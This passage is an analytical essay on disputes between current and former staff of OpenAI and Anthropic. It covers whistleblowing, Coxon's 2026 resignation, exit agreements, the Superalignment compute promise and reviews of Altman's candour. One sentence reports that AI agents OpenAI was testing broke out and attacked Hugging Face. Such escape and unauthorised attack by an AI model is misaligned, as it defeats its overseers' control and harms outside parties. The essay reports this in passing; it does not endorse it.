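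Altman and Brockman were current staff, but they were also responsible for the priorities Leike criticised. Their reply is close to a company statement, and it doesn't show what researchers below them thought of his complaint.

### Joshua Achiam's case against the Right to Warn letter

One researcher who had stayed at OpenAI, Joshua Achiam, argued with departed colleagues under his own name the following month. He was answering *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), a letter by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Four of the signers still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously, according to NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks’*. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) reported that Kokotajlo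 said they feared retaliation.

The signers reasoned that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell governments about them. The law protects employees who report crimes, but much of what worried the signers was legal. They therefore asked companies for four commitments:

- to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risk;
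- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form and thought the spirit of the letter was sensible, but he called its last commitment "obviously crazy". His first reason was that confidential information from a leading lab can be dangerous in itself. For example, an employee who wants to prove that a model can help someone break into a power grid might publish the instructions that worry her. OpenAI's spokesperson gave a similar reason, mentioning "bad actors" who could misuse its technology, according to Android Authority (2024).

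Achiam's other reason was about trust inside the company. Product teams invite safety staff to sensitive meetings because they expect them to keep what they hear confidential. He argued that if a safety researcher announces that she will criticise a launch in public whenever she feels morally obliged to, they will stop inviting her, and she will learn about the next risky product too late to change it.

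Achiam also said the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose what they liked. This is an exaggeration, because the signers accepted that employees should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. Until one existed, they wanted employees to be free to go public. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate, so an employee who distrusted her company could have decided this for herself. Even thezvi, who sided with the signers on most points, thought the fourth commitment went too far.

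Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, replied to Achiam that colleagues had sought her out to discuss the ethics of launches because they trusted her to be reasonable, even though they knew she might delay or stop a launch. This is a counterexample to the idea that product teams shut out anyone who might block them. But her experience was at a different company from Achiam's, and it involved objections she made internally, whereas he was mainly worried about people who would take theirs outside.

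### How free were OpenAI's staff to criticise it?

According to Achiam, the letter also threatened a freedom lab employees already had. He wrote that they had talked publicly about catastrophic risk for years with the support of lab leaders, and that the only limit was that they must not share confidential information.

Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal in April 2024 is hard to reconcile with this. He said that he shared a memo about OpenAI's weak security with the board after a major security incident, and that the company gave him a formal warning for it. OpenAI later dismissed him, officially for leaking information. He said that he had removed the confidential parts of the document he was accused of leaking, and that someone at the company told him he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo. Only his side is public in any detail. If he is right, an OpenAI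 employee could get into serious trouble for telling the board about a risk.

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR, described milder pressures. She wrote that she and many others had felt unable to share honest criticism of the labs beyond a small circle. Confidentiality agreements were one cause, but labs could also become less keen to collaborate with critics or make life harder for critics' friends who still worked there.

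Achiam and Barnes may both be right, because they are talking about different kinds of speech. A lab can let its staff say AI might kill everyone, which is a claim about the technology, and still resent an employee who says her manager rushed last month's tests. The letter's signers wanted to protect the employee who complains about the tests.

### Influence that outsiders can't see

The best argument for staying is that outsiders rarely see what it achieves. If Askell talks a product team out of a harmful feature, the public never learns that the feature was considered, whereas her resignation after failing to persuade them would make the news. The public record therefore contains more failures of internal persuasion than successes, and someone who judges a lab by its resignations will probably underestimate how much its safety staff achieve.

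But an employee who never persuades anybody can make the same argument, and outsiders can't tell her apart from Askell. Some people who left OpenAI had also tried to change it from within, from positions of some influence. Leike led a team, and Kokotajlo said he had told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed afterwards.

Former employees have supported parts of the defence too. Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written rules for assessing severe risks, well drafted and thorough, but he worried that the teams applying it might not get enough time and would have nowhere to turn if they didn't. Daniel Ziegler, another signer, said he had not been afraid to speak up internally while at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021. Neel Nanda, the only signer to give his name while still employed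 at one of the two labs, wrote that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or his former employer, Anthropic.

This praise is more convincing than it would be from a press office, since all three men had just signed a letter that embarrassed the industry. But it is limited, because Ziegler left before ChatGPT existed, and the written rules could be good even if, as Hilton fears, nobody has time to follow them.

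### Cunningham and the economists

In December 2025 the press reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues in a farewell message that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks* summarises the original investigation by WIRED magazine. At least two researchers had left over similar concerns. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy and preferred to release positive ones.

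Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo. He wrote that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects, but that people expect it "to take agency for the outcomes" because it also puts AI into the world. He argued that OpenAI should build solutions as well as point out problems.

Suppose one of the economists finds that AI will soon eliminate most bookkeeping jobs. Kwon might want her to publish the finding with a plan for retraining bookkeepers, or to hold it back until somebody has a plan. The part of his memo that reached the press fits both readings, and Cunningham's complaint would be fair only if Kwon meant the second. OpenAI could show which it does by listing the studies its economists finished alongside those it released. It did publish uncomfortable work in 2023, when *GPTs are GPTs* identified the professions most exposed to automation, but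 Cunningham was complaining about a change since then.

Like Altman and Brockman in 2024, Kwon was an executive defending decisions he shared responsibility for, so his memo is poor evidence of what Cunningham's fellow economists thought.

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On the evening of 8 September 2026, US time, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic. He joined Anthropic because it was known for its safety work, according to *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Reporter.gr's Greek report of his interview with the Wall Street Journal.

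Coxon made his argument in a series of posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries in full in Turkish. He expected AI systems to become superhuman soon, able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. He wrote that the people building these systems sincerely believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. In his account, many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build superhuman AI first.

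Coxon considered this a reckless gamble for a private company. Trying to make superintelligence safe in a hurry "should require extraordinary confidence" that there is no better course, he wrote in a post quoted by Financial Express (2026). He thought there was a better course, because recent warnings had made it easier for American labs to agree on a slower pace. In one such warning, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. He thought preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by urging researchers at the labs to demand different conditions rather than keep their heads down.

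He said neither company was "acting responsibly", but he did not claim to have witnessed misconduct at Anthropic. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He told the Wall Street Journal that he had found its safety efforts sincere. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* likewise pointed out that he had called the safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he had exposed very little that Anthropic wanted to hide.

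Coxon also gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before the end of the six-month vesting period for new employees, so he no longer had any reason to talk up the company's value. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, so he probably wasn't attacking Anthropic to benefit those shares.

### What Hubinger and Marks agreed with

Coxon's colleagues responded very differently from the executives who had answered Leike. Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who led another safety team there, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction,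 perhaps in the next few years, and that senior staff tend to be the most worried. Joe Benton, also a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Marks also confirmed Coxon's explanation of why the companies carry on. He blamed commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing against less responsible developers. Nolan reported that Marks also said researchers still have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

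A departing employee and at least two who stayed agreed that the danger is real and that people inside the labs know it. They agreed less about how soon it might arrive: Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, little more than four years away, while Hubinger's figure covers ten years. Hubinger also said he thought the risk from present models was low, and referred readers to Anthropic's latest risk report. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. A reader who saw only "Jacob is correct" might have concluded that Hubinger considered Anthropic's current products a threat to humanity.

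Hubinger and Coxon differed most over how to judge the company. Coxon wrote that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, whereas Hubinger believed it was "trying its best". Both could be right, because a company can do something as well as anyone could and still be wrong to have started. Coxon was mainly objecting to Anthropic being in the AI race, while Hubinger was talking about how it conducts itself there. At least in the posts that TheWrap (2026) quoted, he does not say whether Anthropic ought to be in the race at all.

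They also drew different practical conclusions. Marks wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", but that he worked on safety at Anthropic because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely. This is a version of the argument for influence from inside. Coxon could make it less easily because he had worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. Two people with the same beliefs about the danger could reasonably make different choices if one worked on capabilities and the other on safety.

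### How much did their agreement cost them?

It took some courage for Hubinger and Marks to back a colleague who had just accused their employer of gambling with people's lives. But the claim that AI could kill everyone was already acceptable at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had warned of the dangers himself, and *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that within days he said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". This is the kind of public worry, supported by lab leaders, that Achiam had described in 2024. Employees who repeat it are hardly defying anyone, though they do show that they sincerely believe it, or are at least willing to say so.

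According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), some sceptics also think companies talk about the threat to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that it was a "marketing stunt".

Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence is harder to dismiss. A company might profit from a reputation for building dangerously powerful machines, but much less from the news that it doesn't know how to control their successors. The statement also came at an awkward time, because Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell its shares to the public, and Nolan reported that it hoped to list within weeks at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Of everything Coxon's colleagues wrote that week, this admission deserves the most weight, because Hubinger was well placed to know whether a plan existed and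 had reasons to keep quiet if it didn't.

Amodei's agreement showed, according to paddo, that the disagreement "was never about the facts". That is mostly right about Anthropic, where both sides acknowledged the danger but differed over what to do about it. But Coxon had also made a factual claim, that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, and his supporters at Anthropic were in no position to confirm it. Some people at OpenAI clearly had absorbed them. A few days before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for "extreme caution" and written that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. After the resignation, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Coxon had written "many", so these two exceptions don't refute him, though a survey of OpenAI's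 staff might.

Readers can also easily overestimate how widely Anthropic's staff agreed with Coxon, because reporters concentrated on his colleagues' support, which was the surprising part of the story. Employees who thought he was exaggerating had little to gain from attacking a departing colleague whose posts more than 100 million people had seen, and they could stay silent. The named supporters show that people in senior safety posts could agree with him, but not that most of the company did.

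A simpler reason Coxon got a warmer response than Leike is that most of us would find what Coxon said easier to accept about ourselves. Leike had accused OpenAI's leaders of choosing products over safety, and they could have agreed only by admitting it. Coxon described Anthropic's people as well-informed and well-meaning, and trapped in a race.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Much of what Coxon's colleagues said in September had already appeared, in more diplomatic language, in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter on slowing AI development. Its signers wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. They said competition makes it hard for companies to slow down alone, so an international effort should produce the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The letter later had 1,386 signers, according to Financial Express.

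Like the 2023 petition, the July 2026 letter was a mass letter from people inside the AI industry, but employees took different risks in signing it. The petition's signers were defying the board that controlled their company. Those who signed the 2026 letter were joining Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, as well as Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic employees had no reason to fear retaliation for signing alongside their chief executive. They might have felt some pressure to sign, but probably not much. At OpenAI in 2023, anyone who still refused at the end of the day was conspicuous. The 2026 signers came from several companies, including large ones such as Google and Meta, where someone who hadn't signed wouldn't stand out.

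The petition's signers also demanded something the directors could do the next morning, and threatened to leave if the directors refused. The 2026 signers made no threats and asked for tools that someone might use later, so it is difficult to say what they had agreed on. One signer might have wanted a slowdown to begin at once. Another might have thought that development should continue at full speed for now, but that it would be prudent to have a way to slow it. Both could sign in good faith, just as Campbell and Murati had signed the petition with different hopes for what would follow.

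The letter also doesn't show that its signers disapproved of their own employers. They blamed competition, so an Anthropic employee could sign while believing that her company was behaving as well as anyone could in the circumstances. The letter is better evidence that well over a thousand people in the industry thought the current pace might become dangerous, even though their jobs and often their savings depended on AI development.

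### Staff begin to organise

Coxon's resignation turned some of this general support for a slowdown into pressure on particular companies. In an internal group chat, one Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", and another was glad that he had "[taken] the group chat public", The Irish Times reported in an article from the New York Times. Reporters spoke to a dozen employees at several labs, who described discussions in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Six said that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place.

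Two days after Coxon's posts, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, an attempt to make this pressure last. Its organisers wanted to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin told lab employees that they might be wondering whether to leave, and asked them to think about how to use their leverage if they stayed.

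Her suggestion partly answers Achiam's worry about trust. A product team can stop inviting one safety researcher to meetings if she threatens to speak out, but it can't so easily exclude half the people it depends on. OpenAI's employees showed this kind of collective power in 2023. It is unknown whether a similar share of staff would take the same risk for a safety demand, and the number of people in a group chat is not a reliable indication of how many would.

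Executives told staff they were willing to listen. Altman said in an employee meeting that OpenAI would slow down alongside rival labs, according to two people who attended. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. But people familiar with the matter said the companies feared breaking competition law if they agreed with each other to pause, and Chinese labs might catch up during a pause.

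### Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues

Zarkesh had worked at Anthropic far longer than Coxon. He joined in October 2024 and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He addressed his letter, dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, to his colleagues. Its argument is mostly about the belief, which Coxon and Marks had both described, that Anthropic must stay ahead because its competitors are less responsible.

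Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company attracts altruistic people. This worries him because people who are convinced that their lab is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can justify a weaker safety rule as necessary to keep that lead. He thinks Anthropic's strategy shows this happening. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

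Zarkesh gives two recent examples of policies that he thinks gave way to competition. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development on its own under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to drop "zero data retention", in which a provider does not keep its customers' data. Anyone can check that these changes happened, but it is Zarkesh's interpretation that competitive pressure caused them, a plausible one from someone who worked there for nearly two years.

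The more original argument in his letter is that Anthropic's employees have an incentive to keep distrusting other labs, because the company justifies its speed by distrusting them. An engineer who came to believe that OpenAI takes the risks seriously would have to ask why she is working so hard to beat it. That question is painful for someone who took the job to do good, and her colleagues have the same reasons to avoid it. Zarkesh writes that he did not recognise how much this had affected his own thinking until he left.

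Coxon had made a similar observation two months earlier, telling Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. But the two former employees differ about OpenAI itself. Coxon, who had worked there for more than two years, thought many of its people had not grasped the stakes. Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations over three months, including some with employees of other labs, and came away thinking that Anthropic's competitors had come to share many of its concerns. Coxon had the closer view, while Zarkesh's is more recent but comes from people who knew they were talking to a former employee of a rival lab.

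Zarkesh cites OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses as evidence of good faith. These figures measure how well a model predicts text, and labs normally guard them closely. Competitors could use them to agree on how fast to proceed. He admits that OpenAI may favour this measure because it suits the company's position, and that it is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, but he still calls the disclosure "a true olive branch". According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on the letter, he complained that Amodei had dismissed it in a single sentence.

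According to the same report, Zarkesh now believes he was too prejudiced against Altman. While at Anthropic, he thought OpenAI was careless about some risks, and he still finds the distrust understandable given the two companies' history. He wants Altman and Amodei to talk to each other more. Whether this would help depends partly on whether Altman keeps his word, and Murati and Sutskever, who had worked with him for years, are better witnesses on that than a former employee of a competitor. Zarkesh writes that any agreement to slow down will contain ambiguities, even with outside evaluators, and that each lab will have to trust the others to respect the spirit of the agreement.

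## Which disputes between insiders were later settled, and by what evidence?

Since 2023, OpenAI's insiders have disagreed about several facts that bear on whether Altman and the company keep their word. In some of these disputes, documents or testimony that came out later showed who was right. People who were right about one matter sometimes overstated another, so it helps to take the disputes one at a time.

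### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had departing employees sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those who refused to sign stood to lose their vested (already earned) equity.

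Altman responded that Saturday. He wrote that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling it, but added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

The following Wednesday, Piper published some of OpenAI's own documents. In one letter, the company told departing employees to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", its term for their equity. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, signed the letter, according to the extract from Piper's report that Hasnain posted. Some departing employees got only seven days to sign. When one man declined and looked for a lawyer, the company told him instead that it could stop him selling his equity, Vox reported.

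After this, nobody could seriously deny that OpenAI had made the threats, and the company changed its policy within days. In a memo to former employees, it wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units" and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, except in agreements that bound both sides. It did not mention tender offers in the memo, although it had threatened to exclude people from share sales when they resisted.

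The leaked papers show that OpenAI threatened to take equity, but not that it ever did, so they do not contradict Altman's statement that the company never took any.

What Altman knew is harder to establish. According to Business Insider, he had signed incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. The documents gave the company almost arbitrary power over that equity. Gizmodo concluded that the leaked documents "suggest Altman did know". His signature shows that he had the chance to know, but chief executives sign a lot of long legal documents, and other people had signed the threatening letters. He could have approved the power in 2023 without knowing that his staff were using it against people who left. However, an employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", so this wasn't a standard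 clause that a busy executive might reasonably skip.

Kwon's account is easier to test. He told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was "on me". But he had signed a letter that made the threat explicitly. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed a document with similar language as late as 29 April 2024.

Todor Markov, a former employee, later told a court that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew of the agreements. It is settled that the threats existed, but not whether Altman knew about them. Emails or messages in which he discussed the exit terms could settle that question.

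### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

According to Platformer, Kokotajlo's one specific complaint to the New York Times in June 2024 was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw said tests of Bing in India had not involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

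The claim mattered because, if true, it meant Microsoft had bypassed a review process it had agreed to. The deployment safety board was a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI. In a response prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the board's processes dated to 2021, that it reviewed models before their "first release or downstream deployment", and that GPT-4 had gone through this review. Both accounts could be true, because the companies could have reviewed the model before its public launch in 2023 but not before a test in 2022.

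The public already had some evidence of a test. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered Bing's unruly chatbot months before it became notorious in the United States. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". A user who received a rude answer could confirm that a chatbot existed, but could not tell which model had produced the answer.

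In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal documents. They reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the safety board's clearance. Microsoft has since reversed its position and confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing there. Madhyamam Online says the confirmation came after the investigation but doesn't quote it or give a date, so the timing is less certain than the reversal.

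The evidence therefore supported Kokotajlo's cautious claim better than the company's flat denial. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that the review requirement had been "kind of completely ignored". However, the lapse did not lead to a security crisis. Microsoft was the company that skipped the review, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

What this shows about Altman is still unclear. In December 2022 he briefed OpenAI's directors for hours without mentioning India, and McCauley heard about "the breach" only because an employee took her aside as she left. If Altman knew about it, he made a serious omission. But Madhyamam Online also reports that Microsoft had not told OpenAI's leadership at the time, in which case he may have had nothing to disclose.

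Another dispute from the same meeting is more damaging to Altman because it concerns something he said. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the committee had approved only one. It had not approved letting users fine-tune the model for particular tasks or deploying the model as a personal assistant. The paperwork apparently settled the dispute for Toner, but OpenAI has not published it.

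### What Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo

The India test and Murati's testimony about Altman are separate disputes, though people often confuse them. Microsoft is accused of skipping a review in India, while Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her the legal department had cleared a model to skip the safety board. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies that model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released about a year after the India test.

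Because of this confusion, readers who hear that Microsoft confirmed the India test may think this supports Murati, though it has no bearing on what Altman said to her. They may also conclude from her testimony that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, which doesn't follow from what she said.

When lawyers asked Murati whether she believed that Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). She also testified that she had checked with Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, according to techyes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026). That makes her answer stronger than if it were only her memory of a conversation against Altman's. Sutskever's 2023 memos to the board include Kwon's Slack reply that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

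Kwon was still an OpenAI executive when his reply became public, and he wrote it before anyone was suing over the matter. The reply is good evidence that Altman's statement was wrong, but weaker evidence that Altman was lying, because a lawyer might also write "confused where sam got that impression" about a colleague who had misunderstood him. An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal" rather than denying it.

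Murati said that her criticism was "completely management related". She was describing a chief executive who made her job harder, and she gave the clearance as an example. The jury later rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, and the verdict did not settle whether Altman deceived Murati.

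### The Superalignment team's 20 percent

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. That much computing power was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike later called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool".

By May 2024 the press was reporting that OpenAI had not delivered the compute. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) listed this among that month's scandals. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team later told The New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

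A figure of 1 or 2 percent doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise of 20 percent, because the two percentages are shares of different totals. OpenAI had promised a share of what it had secured by mid-2023, while the four people were describing a share of the company's total. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by mid-2023. It then owed the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the whole company used 300 units in the first year, the team's 5 would be less than 2 percent of that, and OpenAI would be on schedule.

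The most charitable reading, that OpenAI was keeping its promise, doesn't fit what executives reportedly said at the time. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. She would have been unlikely to say that if OpenAI was keeping it. OpenAI also disbanded the team less than a year into the four-year commitment, so the team could no longer receive the rest of what it was promised.

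Leike and Aschenbrenner were therefore probably right that the team was short of compute, and several colleagues agree with them. The size of the shortfall is only partly settled. To settle the rest, outsiders would need the allocation records and some agreement about what the 20 percent was a percentage of.

Murati appears in this dispute as the executive who told a safety researcher to drop his complaint. Her testimony about Altman may still be accurate, but OpenAI's insiders don't divide neatly into those who stood up for safety and those who didn't.

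### The directors' rival articles and the WilmerHale review

In late May 2024, former and serving OpenAI directors argued with each other in The Economist. Toner and McCauley wrote that AI firms must not govern themselves, and that senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". Taylor and Larry Summers, a former Harvard president who had joined the new board, replied within days. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" over the previous six months, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024).

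Both pairs could be describing their own experience accurately. Someone who has just lost his job for a lack of candour, and regained it, has a strong reason to be candid with the next board. His conduct in early 2024 is therefore weak evidence about how he treated the previous directors.

Taylor and Summers also relied on an outside review by WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the committee they led. Its lawyers went through 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. The firm concluded that worries about unsafe products, weak security or overly fast development had not led to the dismissal, Business Insider reported. In his statement to The TED AI Show, which Transformer transcribed, Taylor added that OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors, customers and business partners were not the reason either.

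These conclusions are about why the directors acted, and they could all be true even if Altman had repeatedly lied to the board. Toner said the directors dismissed him because they could no longer believe what he told them, which is not among the reasons the firm rejected. In its published summary of about 800 words, OpenAI acknowledged a "breakdown in trust". The review cleared Altman to remain chief executive, but OpenAI did not publish any finding on which of the directors' specific allegations were true.

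Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not released the report to employees, the press or the public, but no written report existed. People involved in the investigation told The New Yorker that the lawyers had given their findings orally to Summers and Taylor. Taylor said that after these briefings there had been "no need for a formal written report". One person close to the investigation said it had not concluded that Altman was a model of integrity.

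Insiders also disagree about how thorough the review was. Six people close to it alleged that its design limited transparency, and an employee who was interviewed said that the investigators cared only about the events of November and not about Altman's longer record. Some of the lawyers answered that they had "followed the facts wherever they led". During the crisis, Altman texted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, after which "bret handles the investigation". Someone under investigation should not suggest who runs it, though Altman's text doesn't prove that Taylor handled it badly.

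Later evidence has settled part of the dispute between the directors. Toner said that executives had complained about Altman and later played down their complaints, and Transformer took Murati to be one of them. In 2026 Murati testified that Altman was "not always" candid with her, and she told The Newyorker that everything she had shared with the board was accurate. Her statements and Sutskever's memos together establish that senior leaders did complain. Only the former directors' word supports the claim that executives used the phrase "psychological abuse", the harshest that Toner attributed to them.

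Taylor and Summers did not deny Toner's claim that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. They replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director then, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. But when one side makes a factual claim and the other replies that it wasn't important, the claim is probably true. The directors disagreed about whether a chief executive should have told the board about a launch he expected to be minor.

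Altman and the former directors had a similar dispute about the OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman personally owned the $175 million fund, and the directors were surprised to learn this. He says he did not benefit from it, but that doesn't answer their complaint that he had failed to tell them.

### Claims that did not hold up

The critics were wrong about some things. Soon after Altman's dismissal, press reports citing unnamed sources said that OpenAI researchers had warned the board of a technical breakthrough. Many readers concluded that the directors had removed Altman because the breakthrough frightened them. Toner rejected this explanation, as Fortune (2024) reported, and the conclusions of WilmerHale, the law firm her successors hired, also contradict it. Researchers may still have sent a warning, but there is little reason to think it led to the dismissal when Toner and her successors' lawyers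 agree that it didn't.

Toner overstated how Altman left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran before OpenAI. She said on The TED AI Show that he "was actually fired", but she had not worked there and was repeating what she had read. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has written that "we didn't want him to leave, just to choose" between the two jobs, and says that he and his colleagues had no legal power to fire anyone. Toner's claim had some basis, since several Y Combinator partners said they had lost trust in Altman, and Graham reportedly told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Altman seems to have left under pressure rather than been fired.

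Toner was also too confident about how the crisis at OpenAI ended. She said employees had been told that either the company would be destroyed or Altman would return with a board he chose, and that neither happened. But the three directors who took over were the three Altman had named in his text to Nadella. One of them, D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss him, so this was hardly a board of loyalists, though the outcome was still closer to what employees had been told to expect than Toner acknowledged.

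No former employee in these cases was wrong about something they had personally seen. The breakthrough theory came from unnamed sources and guesses about other people's motives, and Toner learned about Y Combinator second-hand. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest checking whether a witness was in a position to know.

### What each kind of evidence could settle

Documents resolved the exit-agreement dispute fastest. After Vox published the letters, OpenAI could not plausibly deny the threats, and people no longer had to take former staff at their word. Documents were much less useful for establishing what people knew or intended, as the argument about Altman's signature shows.

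Official records can also be wrong. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director, objected when the nonprofit was setting up its for-profit arm. According to notes made at the time, he voted against the plan, but the minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

Sworn testimony helped when the dispute was about private conversations. Without it, the public would have had only Toner's account of what executives told the board and Murati's earlier attempts to play it down. But the testimony about GPT-4 Turbo is persuasive largely because Kwon's message supports it. Perjury laws discourage witnesses from inventing a conversation, but do little to correct honest mistakes about what the other person meant.

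The WilmerHale review could have settled more than either. Its lawyers had access to documents and people that no reporter could demand to see, and they might have gone through Toner's allegations one by one. Because they wrote no report, outsiders know what the review ruled out as the board's motive but little else about its findings. Readers can't check the firm's reasoning, and a later investigator would have to start again. Journalists, who had no legal powers, made more of the evidence public.

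These disputes are too few and too closely related to show that former staff are usually right. There are only about a dozen, all of them concern OpenAI, and most concern Altman. They also involve the same few people, so if Toner, Murati and Sutskever had each formed a mistaken view of Altman by talking to one another, that mistake would affect several of the disputes.

These disputes are also far from a random sample. Reporters pursue accusations they think they might confirm, and Musk's lawyers looked for evidence that would embarrass OpenAI. True accusations are easier to settle than false ones. Somebody can leak a threatening letter if a company sent one, but there is no letter to leak when the accusation is false, and it may be forgotten.

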